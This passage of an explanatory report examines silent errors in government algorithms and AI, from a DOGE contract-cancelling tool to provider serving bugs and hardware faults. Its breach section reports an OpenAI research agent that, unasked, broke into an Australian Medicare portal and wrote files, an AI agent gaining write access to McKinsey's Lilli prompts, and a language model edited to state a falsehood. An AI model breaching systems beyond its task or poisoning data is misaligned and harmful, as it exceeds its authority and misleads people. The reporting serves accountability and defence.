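| December 2025, as first published | The Detail | Over 17,000 | 1,019 | Thousands |
| December 2025, corrected | Marks | 12,800 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| March 2026 | Beyond the Vote | 13,700 | 9,600 | About 500 |
| April 2026 | National Audit Office | 14,156 | 9,010 | 628 |
| 27 July 2026 | Marks | 14,400 | 9,300 | 100 |

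Correcting the mistake explains only part of the change. Eligible parents had good reason to call quickly, and HMRC could close their cases within weeks. Ineligible cases took longer, and many of those claimants had presumably not replied at all. Only 8% of the cases closed by the end of December were ineligible, but by February the proportion was 41%. Judged on the December figures, the travel data would have seemed almost worthless.

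Later changes in the figures are smaller and mostly reflect appeals and differences in definition. The auditors' April figure for ineligible claimants is about 500 lower than HMRC's for the same month because the auditors counted 507 reopened cases as unresolved. Dunton (2026), in *HMRC ‘must learn lessons’ from botched crackdown on Child Benefit fraud*, reported more than 8,000 eligible claimants. That number seems to leave out another 5,327 whose payments had also stopped but whom HMRC had cleared with a late payroll check.

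The final numbers are still uncertain in both directions. Some people counted as ineligible may be eligible but never answered. Others may have been counted as eligible while living abroad, because from late October HMRC let claimants confirm their residence by telephone without documents. The National Audit Office thinks this probably lowered the standard of evidence.

### Bad data or a missing check?

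In mid-November 2025, after apologising to families, HMRC sent the Cabinet Office an internal report defending the data share. The Detail obtained the report under freedom-of-information law. In it, HMRC acknowledged "some issues" in the enquiry process but maintained that the exchange with the Home Office "continues to work as expected and agreed". HMRC still expected to find about 64% of the cases ineligible.

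Under that forecast, at most 36% of claimants could be eligible. By the end of that month, according to HMRC's corrected figures, 45% of all the families had already proved eligible. The pilot's 61% excluded people cleared by the payroll check, and HMRC may have meant its forecast to exclude them too. If so, the comparable final figure is about 50%, still well short of the forecast.

The narrower claim, that the data share worked as agreed, is better supported. The Home Office had warned HMRC not to use the travel data in isolation, and even the unplanned five-year period was within the terms of the agreement. But the agreement covered only one step in the pipeline, and HMRC had changed a later step that had previously protected some families from known gaps in the data.

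The National Audit Office put most of the blame on how HMRC managed the change. No senior official was responsible for the whole exercise, staff made key decisions without enough scrutiny, and nobody formally assessed the risk of moving the payroll check. As a result, HMRC suspended more eligible claimants than it needed to. The auditors also thought the idea promising and said HMRC should not be deterred from trying new methods. HMRC estimated that the first rollout had saved £60 million, compared with the £128 million it had assumed for the year.

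Politicians, too, focused on the payroll check. The BBC's *HMRC's suspension of child benefit payments 'cavalier'* reported that the chair of the Treasury Committee called dropping it a "costly error". In *Child Benefit*, Tomlinson (2026), a Treasury minister, told parliament that removing it had incorrectly brought some customers into the exercise. The Detail, however, attributed the mistakes to flaws in the Home Office data.

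Judging by the auditors' figures, HMRC's failure to run the payroll check first probably explains less than half of the wrongful suspensions. The late check cleared 5,327 people, or 38% of the 14,156 who had proved eligible by April. If HMRC had run it first, it would still have suspended 18,467 families, 48% of them eligible, though experienced staff might have cleared a somewhat different number. Preventing the remaining wrongful suspensions would have required better travel data, or a letter to the family before HMRC stopped the money. HMRC has since adopted all three remedies.

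The split between errors from unused bookings and errors from missing returns is unknown, and the National Audit Office did not assess the quality of the Home Office data. The figures for Northern Ireland give some idea of the effect of missing returns. Marks reports that 744 of the 826 claimants there who received an enquiry were eligible. That is 90%, compared with about 60% in the rest of the United Kingdom. The route through Ireland appears to account for most of the difference, because HMRC later found that Northern Irish claimants who had travelled to other destinations were ineligible about as often as everyone else.

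## How do language models and the machines running them fail without an error message?

OxRec's formula always gives the same result for the same record, so an auditor can repeat the calculation and look for mistakes. Language models are harder to recheck. They generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the software calculates a probability for every possible next token, then usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same request can therefore produce different answers even when nothing is broken, and an official who gets a strange summary and tries again may get a normal one.

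Many agencies rent their models from a provider. The agency's program sends text to the provider, whose serving software passes it to one of many computers, and the chips in that computer do the arithmetic. A fault in the program, the serving software or the chips can produce a fluent wrong answer.

### 10,000 characters of each contract

The best-documented government case is a fault in an agency's own program. In February 2025 President Trump ordered a review of federal contracts within 30 days. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no background in government or health care, built a tool to find contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs 170 hospitals, could cancel. He worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting programme that Elon Musk then ran. He started on 17 March and used AI to help write a first version by the next day.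 ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, obtained the code and showed it to half a dozen experts.

The program sent the first 10,000 characters of every contract, about 2,500 words, to an OpenAI model in two passes. It used the first pass to get the contract number, total value and other details, and the second to determine whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for cancellable, which broadly meant that it did not directly support patient care. Before each pass, the program also gave the model a system prompt, a set of standing instructions. The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts.

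The opening pages of these contracts contain little more than summary information, and the actual work may be described much later. An invented contract shows what can go wrong:

> The supplier shall provide scheduling, reporting and maintenance services at three locations. The equipment is every ventilator in the intensive care units.

If the program keeps only the first 100 characters, the model receives the first sentence and "The eq". Scheduling and reporting sound like office work, so "munchable" is a reasonable answer. The whole text clearly shows that the contract is part of patient care, so the answer should be "not munchable".

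Cutting a text short is a valid operation in any common programming language and produces valid text, so it triggers no error. Unless the programmer adds a note, the model also receives no sign that anything is missing. The limit puzzled the experts because OpenAI had models that accepted more than 50 times as much text. Lavingia told ProPublica that he had to use an older model that the VA already had a contract for. That might explain a limit, but the program could still have sent long contracts in several parts or set them aside for a person to read.

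### Invented values and missing evidence

The tool reported that about 1,100 contracts were worth $34 million each, but some were worth as little as $35,000. In some cases the program had given the model an outdated version of a contract, and in others the model returned an irrelevant number from the page. The correct values were in USASpending, a public database of federal spending.

A database lookup normally returns either the stored number or a blank. A language model can generate a plausible number whether or not the text contains the right one, and the number looks the same in both cases. This mistake should still have been easy to find. The 1,100 contracts added up to more than $37 billion, and anyone who sorted the list by value would have seen the same amount over and over.

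For one contract, the model returned "not found" for every field, but the second pass still classified the contract as munchable, "assuming the contract is for administrative or related support services". The contract was actually for maintaining ceiling lifts, which hospital staff use to reposition patients.

Here, the model supplied its own default for blank fields. Nobody seems to have chosen one, as a programmer had in the housing example. One line of ordinary code could have stopped every contract with empty fields before the second pass and sent it to a person.

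Other wrong flags came from poorly designed instructions. The tool marked several contracts for internet service at VA offices as munchable because the service was "multiple layers removed from direct clinical patient care". The Orlando Advocate's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts* reproduces the opening lines of the system prompt, which exempted health-care computer infrastructure that directly supports patient care. The prompt did not define "directly", so it was unclear whether an internet connection qualified. Sending the full text would probably have saved the ceiling lifts, but it would not have saved the internet contracts, because the model's explanation shows that it had correctly identified what they were for.

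The revisions to the prompt probably made false flags more common. ProPublica found that the only clarifications responding to past errors dealt with contracts the tool had failed to flag, and correcting only those errors will push the tool towards flagging more contracts of every kind. Lavingia thought one of these clarifications was added after a DOGE colleague complained that the tool was not aggressive enough.

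### What happened to the flagged contracts

Lavingia acknowledged that the tool made mistakes. "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says," he told ProPublica. He said that VA staff later corrected the wrong values and that no contract was ended without human review. The department's press secretary called the exercise a "commonsense precedent" and said that contracting experts and senior staff reviewed each decision several times.

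ProPublica identified at least two dozen flagged contracts that the VA had since cancelled, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device used in cancer research. This does not prove that the tool caused the cancellations, because the VA had ended nearly 600 contracts and DOGE had been selecting contracts before Lavingia arrived. In that earlier round, some employees had only hours to defend a contract, and an internal email limited the justification to 255 characters. Reviewers under such limits could hardly have worked out what the software had left out, but it is not known whether the same limits applied to Lavingia's list.

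The department has not published enough to settle the matter. ProPublica later reported that the VA had sent two senators, Richard Blumenthal and Angus King, a list of contracts that was "riddled with errors and inaccuracies". The evidence for wrong outputs is strong because outsiders examined the code and the contracts, but the evidence that those outputs led to harmful decisions is much weaker.

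### The word "officer"

A reported failure at Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had a similar cause. In early 2026 NBC News, citing two unnamed officials, reported that an AI tool had missorted recruits during the agency's hiring surge the previous autumn. Former police officers could take a four-week online course, while other recruits needed eight weeks of in-person training. According to The Daily Beast's *ICE Barbie’s Recruitment Blitz Hit by Embarrassing Tech Error*, the tool picked out not only former police officers but also people who had worked as a "compliance officer" or had written that they hoped to become an officer.

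The Department of Homeland Security confirmed a technological "snag", so the basic claim does not rest on the anonymous officials alone. The scale is disputed. The department said the error affected 200 of 12,000 hires and that all 200 had reported for full training. The officials said the tool classified most new applicants as experienced officers, many of them wrongly, and they could not say how many had gone out on arrests before the error was discovered. The Independent's *AI error pushed new ICE agents into the field without proper training* relied on the same two sources, so it adds no independent support.

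A high number of supposed police officers would not have looked suspicious, because the department expected experienced officers to make up more than 85% of its new hires. ICE found the mistake after more than a month and began reading the résumés by hand. None of the accounts includes what kind of AI the agency used, and a simple keyword search could have made the same mistake.

### Routing, precision and updates

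Even if an agency sends the complete text with clear instructions, the provider's software can spoil the answer. A provider runs many copies of each model, and a routing program decides which copy handles a request. These copies may differ in their chips, their settings, and the length of text they accept. If the routing program picks the wrong group of computers, the agency may get a worse answer without an error message.

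Rounding errors can also change which word a model picks. Computers store fractions with a limited number of digits, and a common 16-bit format for AI keeps only two or three significant decimal digits. Suppose the next word in a summary is either "eligible", with a probability of 0.4125, or "ineligible", with 0.4124. The 16-bit format rounds both to 0.4121. If one part of the software uses the rounded value for "eligible" and another uses the exact value for "ineligible", the software compares 0.4121 with 0.4124 and picks "ineligible", the less probable word.

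The model itself can also change. Providers often sell a model under a general name that points to the latest version, and under dated names that each stay with one version. An agency that uses the general name may get a new model without changing anything itself. A dated name prevents this, but the provider can still change the routing, the numerical precision or the software that picks the words.

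### Three bugs at Anthropic

In August and early September 2025, three such faults degraded the answers of Claude, the family of language models made by the AI company Anthropic. The models in the table below belong to this family. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes the faults in unusual detail.

| Fault | Began | Models | Published share of requests | Fix or rollback |
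|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour | From 4 September |
| Wrong characters in answers | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | None | 2 September |
| Compiler error in word selection | Late August | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | None | From 4 September |

The routing fault sent ordinary, short requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for texts of up to a million tokens. For more than three weeks, it affected only a small share of requests. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread work across servers, which unintentionally misrouted many more. The share of misrouted requests peaked at 16% two days later.

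These percentages understate how many people the fault affected. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Tasks that need more requests are more likely to have at least one misrouted. If a program sends 20 requests to summarise a case file and each has a 0.8% chance of being misrouted, the chance that at least one is misrouted is 1 − 0.992^20, or about 15%. In Anthropic's system the chances were not independent, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users got many bad answers while others got none.

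The character fault came from a wrong setting on one type of chip. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely fit, so a Thai or Chinese word appeared in an English answer. A reader would notice that at once. The compiler fault was harder to notice because it could replace a likely word with another ordinary one.

In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its software sometimes dropped the most probable token because two steps that should have agreed were working at different precision. Engineers added a workaround. In August 2025, they rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a defect in a fast method for finding the most probable tokens. For some combinations of workload and model, this method returned completely wrong results. For example, if "eligible" has a probability of 95% and is dropped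 from the list, the software has to choose among tokens with a combined probability of 5%.

Whether the defect appeared depended on which operations had run before it and whether debugging tools were on, so the same request could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic never reproduced it on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution. It then switched to the exact method, which was slightly slower.

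### Why the evaluations missed them

Before a change goes live, Anthropic runs standard tests and tries the new version on a small group of users. It says these checks missed the three faults partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake, so a wrong word in the middle of an answer may not change a test score. The test results were also noisy, and the faults caused different symptoms on different platforms, which made the complaints look random.

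Random variation in test scores can easily hide a fault of this size. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and the model normally gets 90% right. A routing fault that affects 0.8% of requests would affect about eight questions. If half of those answers are wrong as a result, accuracy falls by 0.4 percentage points. Chance alone moves the result by about one point from one run to the next (the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 1,000), or 0.0095). To detect the fault, engineers would need many more questions, or questions chosen because they fail when this component is broken.

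A test can also bypass the fault if engineers send their questions directly to a correctly configured server, because the questions don't pass through the routing program that could misdirect them. Anthropic has since promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers.

Users began complaining in early August, before tests detected a problem. Anthropic could not at first distinguish these complaints from the usual ones, and it opened an investigation only in late August. Its privacy rules slowed the investigation by restricting when engineers could read customers' conversations. A government customer would presumably want those rules, although they make it harder for the provider to find out why a summary was wrong.

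Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the notice on its public status page, reported on 12 September that the company had identified the causes. The explanation with the percentages followed on 17 September, six weeks after the routing fault began. Those percentages are for all customers combined, so an agency could not use them to tell which of its own summaries to redo.

Exposure also depended on where a customer bought access. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. The other two faults did not affect these services. Two agencies using the same model in the same week could have had quite different error rates.

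### Changes to the product around the model

Some agencies use a finished product that the provider has built around the model, such as a chat assistant, instead of writing their own program. The provider can also change the software in that product. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that made Claude Code and two related products worse in the spring of 2026.

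On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default setting for how long the model reasons before it answers, because long waits made the program appear frozen. It told users about the change, and most kept the new default. After complaints that the answers had become less intelligent, it restored the old setting on 7 April.

On 26 March, Anthropic introduced a change to reduce computing costs. If a user returned after more than an hour, the software was supposed to delete the model's earlier reasoning once, but a bug made it keep deleting reasoning at every later step of the session. The model kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users saw it repeat itself and forget things. The faulty code had passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of software test. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

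On 16 April, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. Broader tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April. A similar limit could cause an agency's case file summaries to omit an unpaid debt or a pending appeal.

InfoQ (2026), a news site for software developers, points out that Anthropic's staff had been using different versions of the program than its customers. The company now wants more of its staff to use the public version.

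None of these changes altered the underlying models, so an agency using Claude Code would have been exposed to them even if it had insisted on a fixed version of Opus 4.6. It would have avoided all three if its own software had called the model directly through Anthropic's API.

OpenAI has reported comparable problems in Codex, its programming tool. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes the Codex team's investigation after users complained of declining quality. The team found no single large cause. One bug in token selection made answers switch language mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Codex also summarises a conversation when it becomes too long and continues from the summary, and in tests accuracy fell as the number of summaries in a session rose. As with the VA tool's cut-off, the model can no longer use anything missing from the summary.

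Reports from the summer of 2026 are less detailed. IsDown's *Unexpected GPT-5.6 Terra responses* (2026), a copy of an OpenAI status notice, records that on 14 August one of the company's models intermittently returned incomplete or malformed answers for about 11 hours. It does not give the cause or the share of requests affected. Later that month, a paying customer wrote in *Why is GPT-5.6 failing long-context tasks?*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, that the company had acknowledged and fixed a fault sending about 3% of certain ChatGPT requests to a smaller model. This is one customer's account of what OpenAI said, and it should carry little weight until the company's own statement confirms it. If it is accurate, people who had chosen a stronger model sometimes got answers from a weaker one.

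### Wrong arithmetic in the chip

The hardware beneath the serving software can also cause errors. Computers store numbers as bits, which are ones and zeros. The warehouse worker's score of 27 is 0011011 in binary. If an electrical disturbance flips the first bit, the score becomes 1011011, or 91, which is far above the threshold for an investigation.

Error-correcting memory guards against flipped bits by storing check bits. The simplest check bit records whether the number of ones is even or odd. If a flip turns 0011011 into 1011011, the number of ones rises from four to five and the check bit no longer matches. Two flips would leave the number even and go unnoticed. Server memory therefore commonly uses eight check bits for every 64 bits of data, enough to correct any single flip and detect any two. Three or more flips in the same group may still escape detection or cause the circuit to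 "correct" the wrong bit. Researchers have shown that attackers can sometimes cause memory faults deliberately.

Check bits protect a number only while it is in storage. If a defective processor adds 10 and 17 and gets 91, the memory stores 91 with check bits that match. When hardware produces a wrong result and reports no fault, engineers call it silent data corruption. The usual cause is a manufacturing defect or wear in a small part of a chip. That part may fail only for certain operations, numbers or temperatures, so the chip can pass its factory tests.

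In 2021, engineers at Google and Meta brought wide attention to processors that produce wrong results without an error message. Google's engineers reported a few defective processor cores per several thousand machines. Meta's engineers traced missing files to a core that returned 0 instead of 156 for the whole-number part of 1.1 to the power of 53. Because of errors like this, software had treated files with contents as empty and left them out. In 2023, Alibaba reported that about 3.6 in 10,000 processors produced silent errors, based on a count covering more than a million processors.

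Those figures are for general-purpose processors. Language models mostly run on specialised AI chips, for which there is less public evidence. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 such chips, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days and blamed six of them on silent data corruption, a count that includes only the cases somebody caught. In 2025 Meta's engineers put the rate at roughly one fault per thousand devices.

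A large model runs on many chips at once, and Anthropic mentions tens of chips or more for its own models. If one chip in a thousand is defective and each copy of a model needs 30, about 3% of running copies (1 − 0.999^30) include at least one defective chip. The share of wrong answers should be much lower, because a defective chip calculates correctly most of the time and many small errors do not change which word the model produces. Measurements of defective devices and interrupted training runs do not show how large that share is.

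The size of an error depends on which bit is wrong. In the 16-bit format described earlier, changing the last bit of 0.5 gives 0.504, which will rarely matter. Changing the highest bit of the exponent, which sets the number's scale, gives about 1.7 × 10^38. That will probably turn the answer into gibberish, which makes the fault easy to notice. Medium-sized errors are more dangerous because they can change a word and leave the sentence readable. In a 2025 experiment, researchers trained language models on machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn because of silent errors. Most of the individual errors were small, but the models could still end up with different weights from those trained on healthy machines.

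Hardware faults are difficult to tell from software faults by looking at a model's answers. The Codex team found that some of its older hardware gave slightly worse results and removed it, but did not say why the results were worse. The chips may have been defective or running different software. Anthropic's compiler fault was in the software, but it also appeared only on one type of chip, and the same code gave correct results on ordinary processors.

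### What an agency can inspect when it rents a model

| Layer | What the agency can examine | What normally only the provider can see |
|---|---|---|
| The agency's own program | Code, prompts, cut-off lengths, the exact text sent, every answer | Nothing |
| A finished product from the provider | Version number, visible settings, any logs it saves | Hidden instructions, text removed from the conversation |
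| Serving software | The model name requested and returned, response times, answers | Routing, precision, compiler version |
| Hardware | Nothing directly | Which chip did the work, its error records and test results |

An agency can learn a lot from its own records. Stella Laurenzo, a user of Claude Code, analysed 6,852 saved session files containing 234,760 tool calls, the steps in which the model reads a file or runs a command. InfoQ reports that she found the model had shifted from researching first towards editing first, and was reasoning less. Anthropic's explanation does not confirm every claim she made, but the symptoms match closely. She could do this analysis because the program had kept detailed logs on her side, which an agency that stores only the final summary would not have.

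Logs should also record the warnings that providers' interfaces already return. For example, when an answer reaches the maximum length, the interface usually returns the unfinished text with a code indicating that the limit was reached. If the agency's program ignores the code, an official may read a summary that stops just before the evidence in the claimant's favour.

The agency can check the lower layers only through the answers it receives. It can send the same set of cases every day and watch for changes, which is a simple form of known-answer test. If the results get worse, the agency will not know whether the provider changed a setting or a chip is failing. Even the provider may be unable to trace an individual complaint to the hardware that produced the answer. OpenAI's Codex team could do this only after OpenAI improved its feedback function.

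An agency can run a model with published weights on its own computers instead of renting. It can then inspect the routing, the precision and its chips' error records, but it also has to find the faults itself. An agency with four servers would find this harder than Google and Meta, which discovered defective processors partly because they could compare thousands of machines doing similar work.

On the available evidence, the agency's own program is the place to look first for a silent failure. The cut-off in the VA tool applied to every long contract, whereas Anthropic's routing fault affected 16% of requests to one model in its worst published hour. Any programmer at the department could also have found the cut-off in the code without asking the provider.

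## How can a security breach change results as well as leak data?

The faults described so far were accidental. An intruder who gains write access, the ability to change data as well as read it, can cause the same kinds of wrong output on purpose. Such a change is an integrity breach, whereas copying a file without permission is only a confidentiality breach.

### What an intruder could alter

The table uses the same hypothetical housing agency, where the warehouse worker scored 27 and the software flags scores above 60. In this example, the agency also has a language model that summarises case files and answers staff questions. It answers questions using retrieval, which means that the software looks up stored documents and gives them to the model to use in its answer.

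| What the intruder changes | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Source record | Her weekly wage, from $400 to $100 | Her score rises to 79 and the software flags her |
| Threshold | From 60 to 25 | Her score is still 27, but the software flags her and everyone else above 25 |
| Formula or model file | The multiplier, from 40 to 120 | Her score rises to 62, and everyone else's score also rises |
| Retrieved document | The appeal deadline in the staff manual, from 60 days to 30 | The model tells staff that valid appeals are too late |
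| System prompt | A new instruction to ignore evidence that arrived after the application | Summaries leave out payslips that would clear a claimant |
| Log | The entry that recorded one of these changes | Outputs stay the same, but the agency cannot tell which ones are wrong |

Large changes are easier to notice than small ones. If an intruder set the threshold to 25, investigators would have far more cases than usual and would probably ask why. But an intruder who wants a friend's claim approved needs to change only one record, which would barely change the total number of flags. A programmer who reads the formula can see that a multiplier is 120 instead of 40, but altered weights in a large model are much harder to spot.

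An intruder who changes a log can prevent the agency from correcting wrong decisions, even though changing the log does not make any score wrong. Suppose an intruder lowers the threshold for flagging claims from 60 to 25 on 1 March, and the agency discovers this on 1 June. If the log is intact, staff can see the date and the old threshold, list every claim that scored between 25 and 60 in those three months, and reconsider those decisions. If the entry is missing, they do not know how far back to go. If the intruder has changed the date to 1 May, staff will reconsider only one month of decisions and miss everyone the software wrongly flagged in March and April.

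An intruder can also restore the old threshold before leaving. Every setting then looks correct, and the log may be the only sign of the change. Tampering is harder to reconstruct with a language model, which may not write the same summary twice. If the intruder deletes the saved summaries and the old system prompt, running the model again will not show what an official read at the time. Agencies therefore need a copy of the log that nobody can edit from the system it describes.

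### The Lilli breach

In March 2026 a security company announced that it had broken into Lilli, the internal AI platform of the consulting firm McKinsey. Before the breach, McKinsey's technology chief had explained to The Stack, a technology news site, how Lilli works. The firm's documents are cut into short passages and kept in a searchable store. When a consultant asks a question, the software searches for relevant passages, ranks and filters them, and has a language model write an answer that cites the original documents. An assistant bought by a public agency to answer questions about benefit rules would have much the same parts.

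CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* gives the attackers' account. CodeWall, a startup that sells automated security testing, directed an AI agent (a program that uses a language model to carry out a task by itself) at Lilli on 28 February. The company says the agent gained full read and write access to the main database within two hours by using a known type of web flaw. It says the database held 46.5 million chat messages, 57,000 user accounts and the system prompts, which are the instructions for how Lilli should answer, what it should cite and what it should refuse. CodeWall reported the flaw to McKinsey on 1 March and published its account on 9 March.

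The number of prompts the agent could have changed is less clear than later accounts suggest, because CodeWall's own post does not give one. CodeWall counts "95 configs across 12 model types", a category that includes model settings as well as system prompts, and lists these among things the agent found beyond the database. It states separately that the prompts were in the database, which the agent could write to. Commentators merged the two statements. Wharton's *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026), a commentary from the American business school, refers to 95 "writable system prompts", as does a security director quoted in The Stack.

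McKinsey confirmed part of this, telling The Stack that there had been a vulnerability related to Lilli and that it had fixed the problem within hours. Its investigation, with help from an outside forensics firm, found no evidence that CodeWall or anyone else without permission had accessed client data or confidential client information. The statement does not mention write access, system prompts or employees' messages.

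CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, also told The Stack that McKinsey had proofread and amended the post before publication. If so, McKinsey had a chance to object to the claim of write access, which makes the claim somewhat more credible, although the account of McKinsey's review also comes from Price.

The most detailed sceptical analysis is Edward Kiledjian's *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform. Here's what holds up*. Kiledjian, a security analyst with no inside knowledge of the case, thinks the flaw was probably real and serious, but he objects that CodeWall blurs the difference between data its agent could have reached, data it read and data it copied. CodeWall's post contains no screenshots or other proof of what the agent was permitted to do, so the 46.5 million messages may be a count of rows in a table. He also doubts that two hours were enough for what CodeWall claims.

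Kiledjian also disputes CodeWall's statement that a modified prompt "leaves no log trail", since that depends on whether the owner records changes to the database and keeps old versions of the prompts. He seems to be right, because CodeWall was an outsider and could hardly have known everything McKinsey recorded. But McKinsey has not said publicly whether its logs would have shown such a change.

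Later coverage adds little independent evidence. *Incident 1412* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, lists only one report, CodeWall's post. The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours* repeats CodeWall's technical claims, though it notes that the hack also advertised CodeWall.

CodeWall says an attacker could have rewritten Lilli's prompts, but it does not claim to have done so and showed no altered output. There is no public evidence that Lilli gave any consultant an altered answer.

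The case is still useful because we can work out what a user would have seen. If an intruder changes a stored passage, the answer may be wrong, but its citation still leads to the original document. A consultant who opens that document can find the contradiction, unless the intruder has changed it too. If an intruder instead changes the system prompt so that the model ignores certain evidence, every citation may be accurate, and a reader would have to know about the missing document to notice the omission.

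McKinsey's finding about client data therefore does not show whether anyone changed a prompt. Wharton recommends that after such a breach, organisations ask whether the model's behaviour has changed and whether they need to recheck its earlier outputs.

### The OpenAI agent on a Medicare portal

In June 2026 an AI agent got into an Australian government website, although nobody had asked it to attack anything. The site belongs to Services Australia and publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had told it to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another government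 body, the agent turned to the Medicare portal early on 19 June, Australian time, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

The data the agent read seems to have been fairly harmless. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes OpenAI's description of it as "aggregate health statistics and internal file names". OpenAI and the government said there was no evidence the agent had seen patients' records. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor" and said nothing had compromised the Medicare system itself.

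The agent also wrote to the server. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files* attributes this to the authorities but gives no details. Information Age quotes a more specific email from OpenAI to Services Australia. OpenAI said the model had found a way to make the server carry out its instructions, read parts of program files and settings, and managed to "create and read back a small test file". OpenAI found no evidence that the model had deleted data. The quoted passage does not address whether it changed existing files, and no official in these accounts reported an altered statistic.

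Creating a test file proves only that the agent could write somewhere on the server. Servers often let a program write in one folder but not in another, so the agent may not have been able to change the published figures.

Some researchers doubted that this was a hack. *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) reported that archived copies of the portal's code directed every visitor to an entry point that required no login. The files the agent wrote might have been chart images, which the portal had created automatically for each chart since at least 2018. As of September, neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's activity logs.

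The documents published afterwards make the innocent explanation less likely. A chart image that appears automatically differs from a test file that the model creates and reads back, and Services Australia's own security team confirmed a vulnerability on 15 September. But the public must still rely largely on OpenAI's description of what its agent did.

Services Australia did not notice the intrusion for twelve weeks. OpenAI had documented it by 12 August, during a review of billions of agent runs, but did not email the agency until 10 September. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff found it about a day and a half later. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wanted investigators to examine why the government's systems had missed the breach. The Standard's *Australia to mandate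 AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that in November he accepted a recommendation to require AI companies to report such incidents, which had been voluntary until then.

If the agent had changed a spending figure in June, researchers could have been using the altered figure since then. The portal holds totals, not scores for individual claimants, so the change would probably have caused an error in a study or budget estimate rather than a wrong decision about someone's benefit.

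### Software and models altered before they arrive

An intruder can tamper with an agency's systems without breaking into them, by altering software that the agency later installs. Programmers build most software from libraries, which are ready-made pieces of code that other people maintain. One library often depends on several others, and a routine update may download new versions of all of them from a public website. In a supply-chain compromise, someone alters a library or a model before it reaches the user. The agency then downloads it from the usual place, under the usual name, and runs it with the same access as its own software.

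On 8 September 2025, an attacker used a fake security email to take over the npm account of Josh Junon, a programmer who maintained popular JavaScript libraries. npm is the main public collection of such libraries. The attacker then published altered versions of 18 libraries that together had more than two billion downloads a week. One of them, chalk, only colours text on a programmer's screen. Security researchers noticed the change, and the altered versions were available for only about two hours.

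The added code changed data rather than just copying it. When it ran on a web page where someone was making a cryptocurrency payment, it replaced the recipient's address with one of the attacker's. It chose the attacker's address that looked most like the original, so a person glancing at the long string of characters would probably approve the payment. The attacker appears to have made very little money. The same method could replace a bank account number on a benefit form or an income figure sent to a scoring formula, but there is no evidence that this attack changed any government agency's decisions.

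Digital signatures and hashes (short codes calculated from a file's contents) can reveal that somebody changed a file after its publisher released it. They help less when the attacker controls the publisher's account, because the publisher then appears to have released the altered file.

A model can likewise be altered before an agency receives it. In a 2023 demonstration, the French company Mithril Security edited a freely available language model to name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon. The company uploaded the result to Hugging Face, a public website for sharing models, under a name one letter different from the original developer's. The two versions differed in accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points on a standard benchmark. An agency that tested the altered model on general questions would have had little reason to reject it. A model edited to misstate one benefit rule could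 also pass such tests, then give wrong advice only when that rule came up.

An agency that scores people with its own short formula faces little risk from altered models, but the formula usually runs on software libraries written outside the agency.

### Leaked thresholds and rules

A breach that only exposes data can still change later results, because applicants can use leaked rules to adjust what they submit. The hypothetical housing agency's formula is 10 + 40 × (monthly rent ÷ monthly income), and the software flags scores above 60. Anyone who knows the formula and the threshold can calculate that a claim will not be flagged if the rent is no more than 1.25 times the income.

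Suppose a self-employed man pays $750 in rent, earns $2,000 a month, and plans to declare only $450. That would give him a score of 77 and trigger an investigation. If he knows the leaked rule, he can declare $610 instead, score 59, and avoid the flag while still hiding most of his income. The score is then a worse guide to who is hiding income, even though the software calculated it correctly from what he declared and nobody changed a file on the agency's computers. If many people do this, honest claimants with high rent and low wages will make up a growing share of those flagged.

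Such behaviour can leave a trace in the data, with an unusual number of cases just on the favourable side of the threshold. Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover found this pattern in Colombia, where a score based on a household survey determined who could receive social benefits. In the late 1990s, the government released the scoring formula to local officials. At about the same time, the number of families scoring just inside the eligibility limit jumped. Camacho and Conover attributed the jump to corrupt officials rather than to the families. No breach was involved, but a thief who copied such a formula would have the same information as those officials.

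System prompts can reveal similar information. CodeWall says the files its agent found showed exactly how McKinsey had instructed its models and what limits it had set. If an agency's prompt tells the model to look for certain warning signs in a case file, applicants who have read the prompt know what to leave out.

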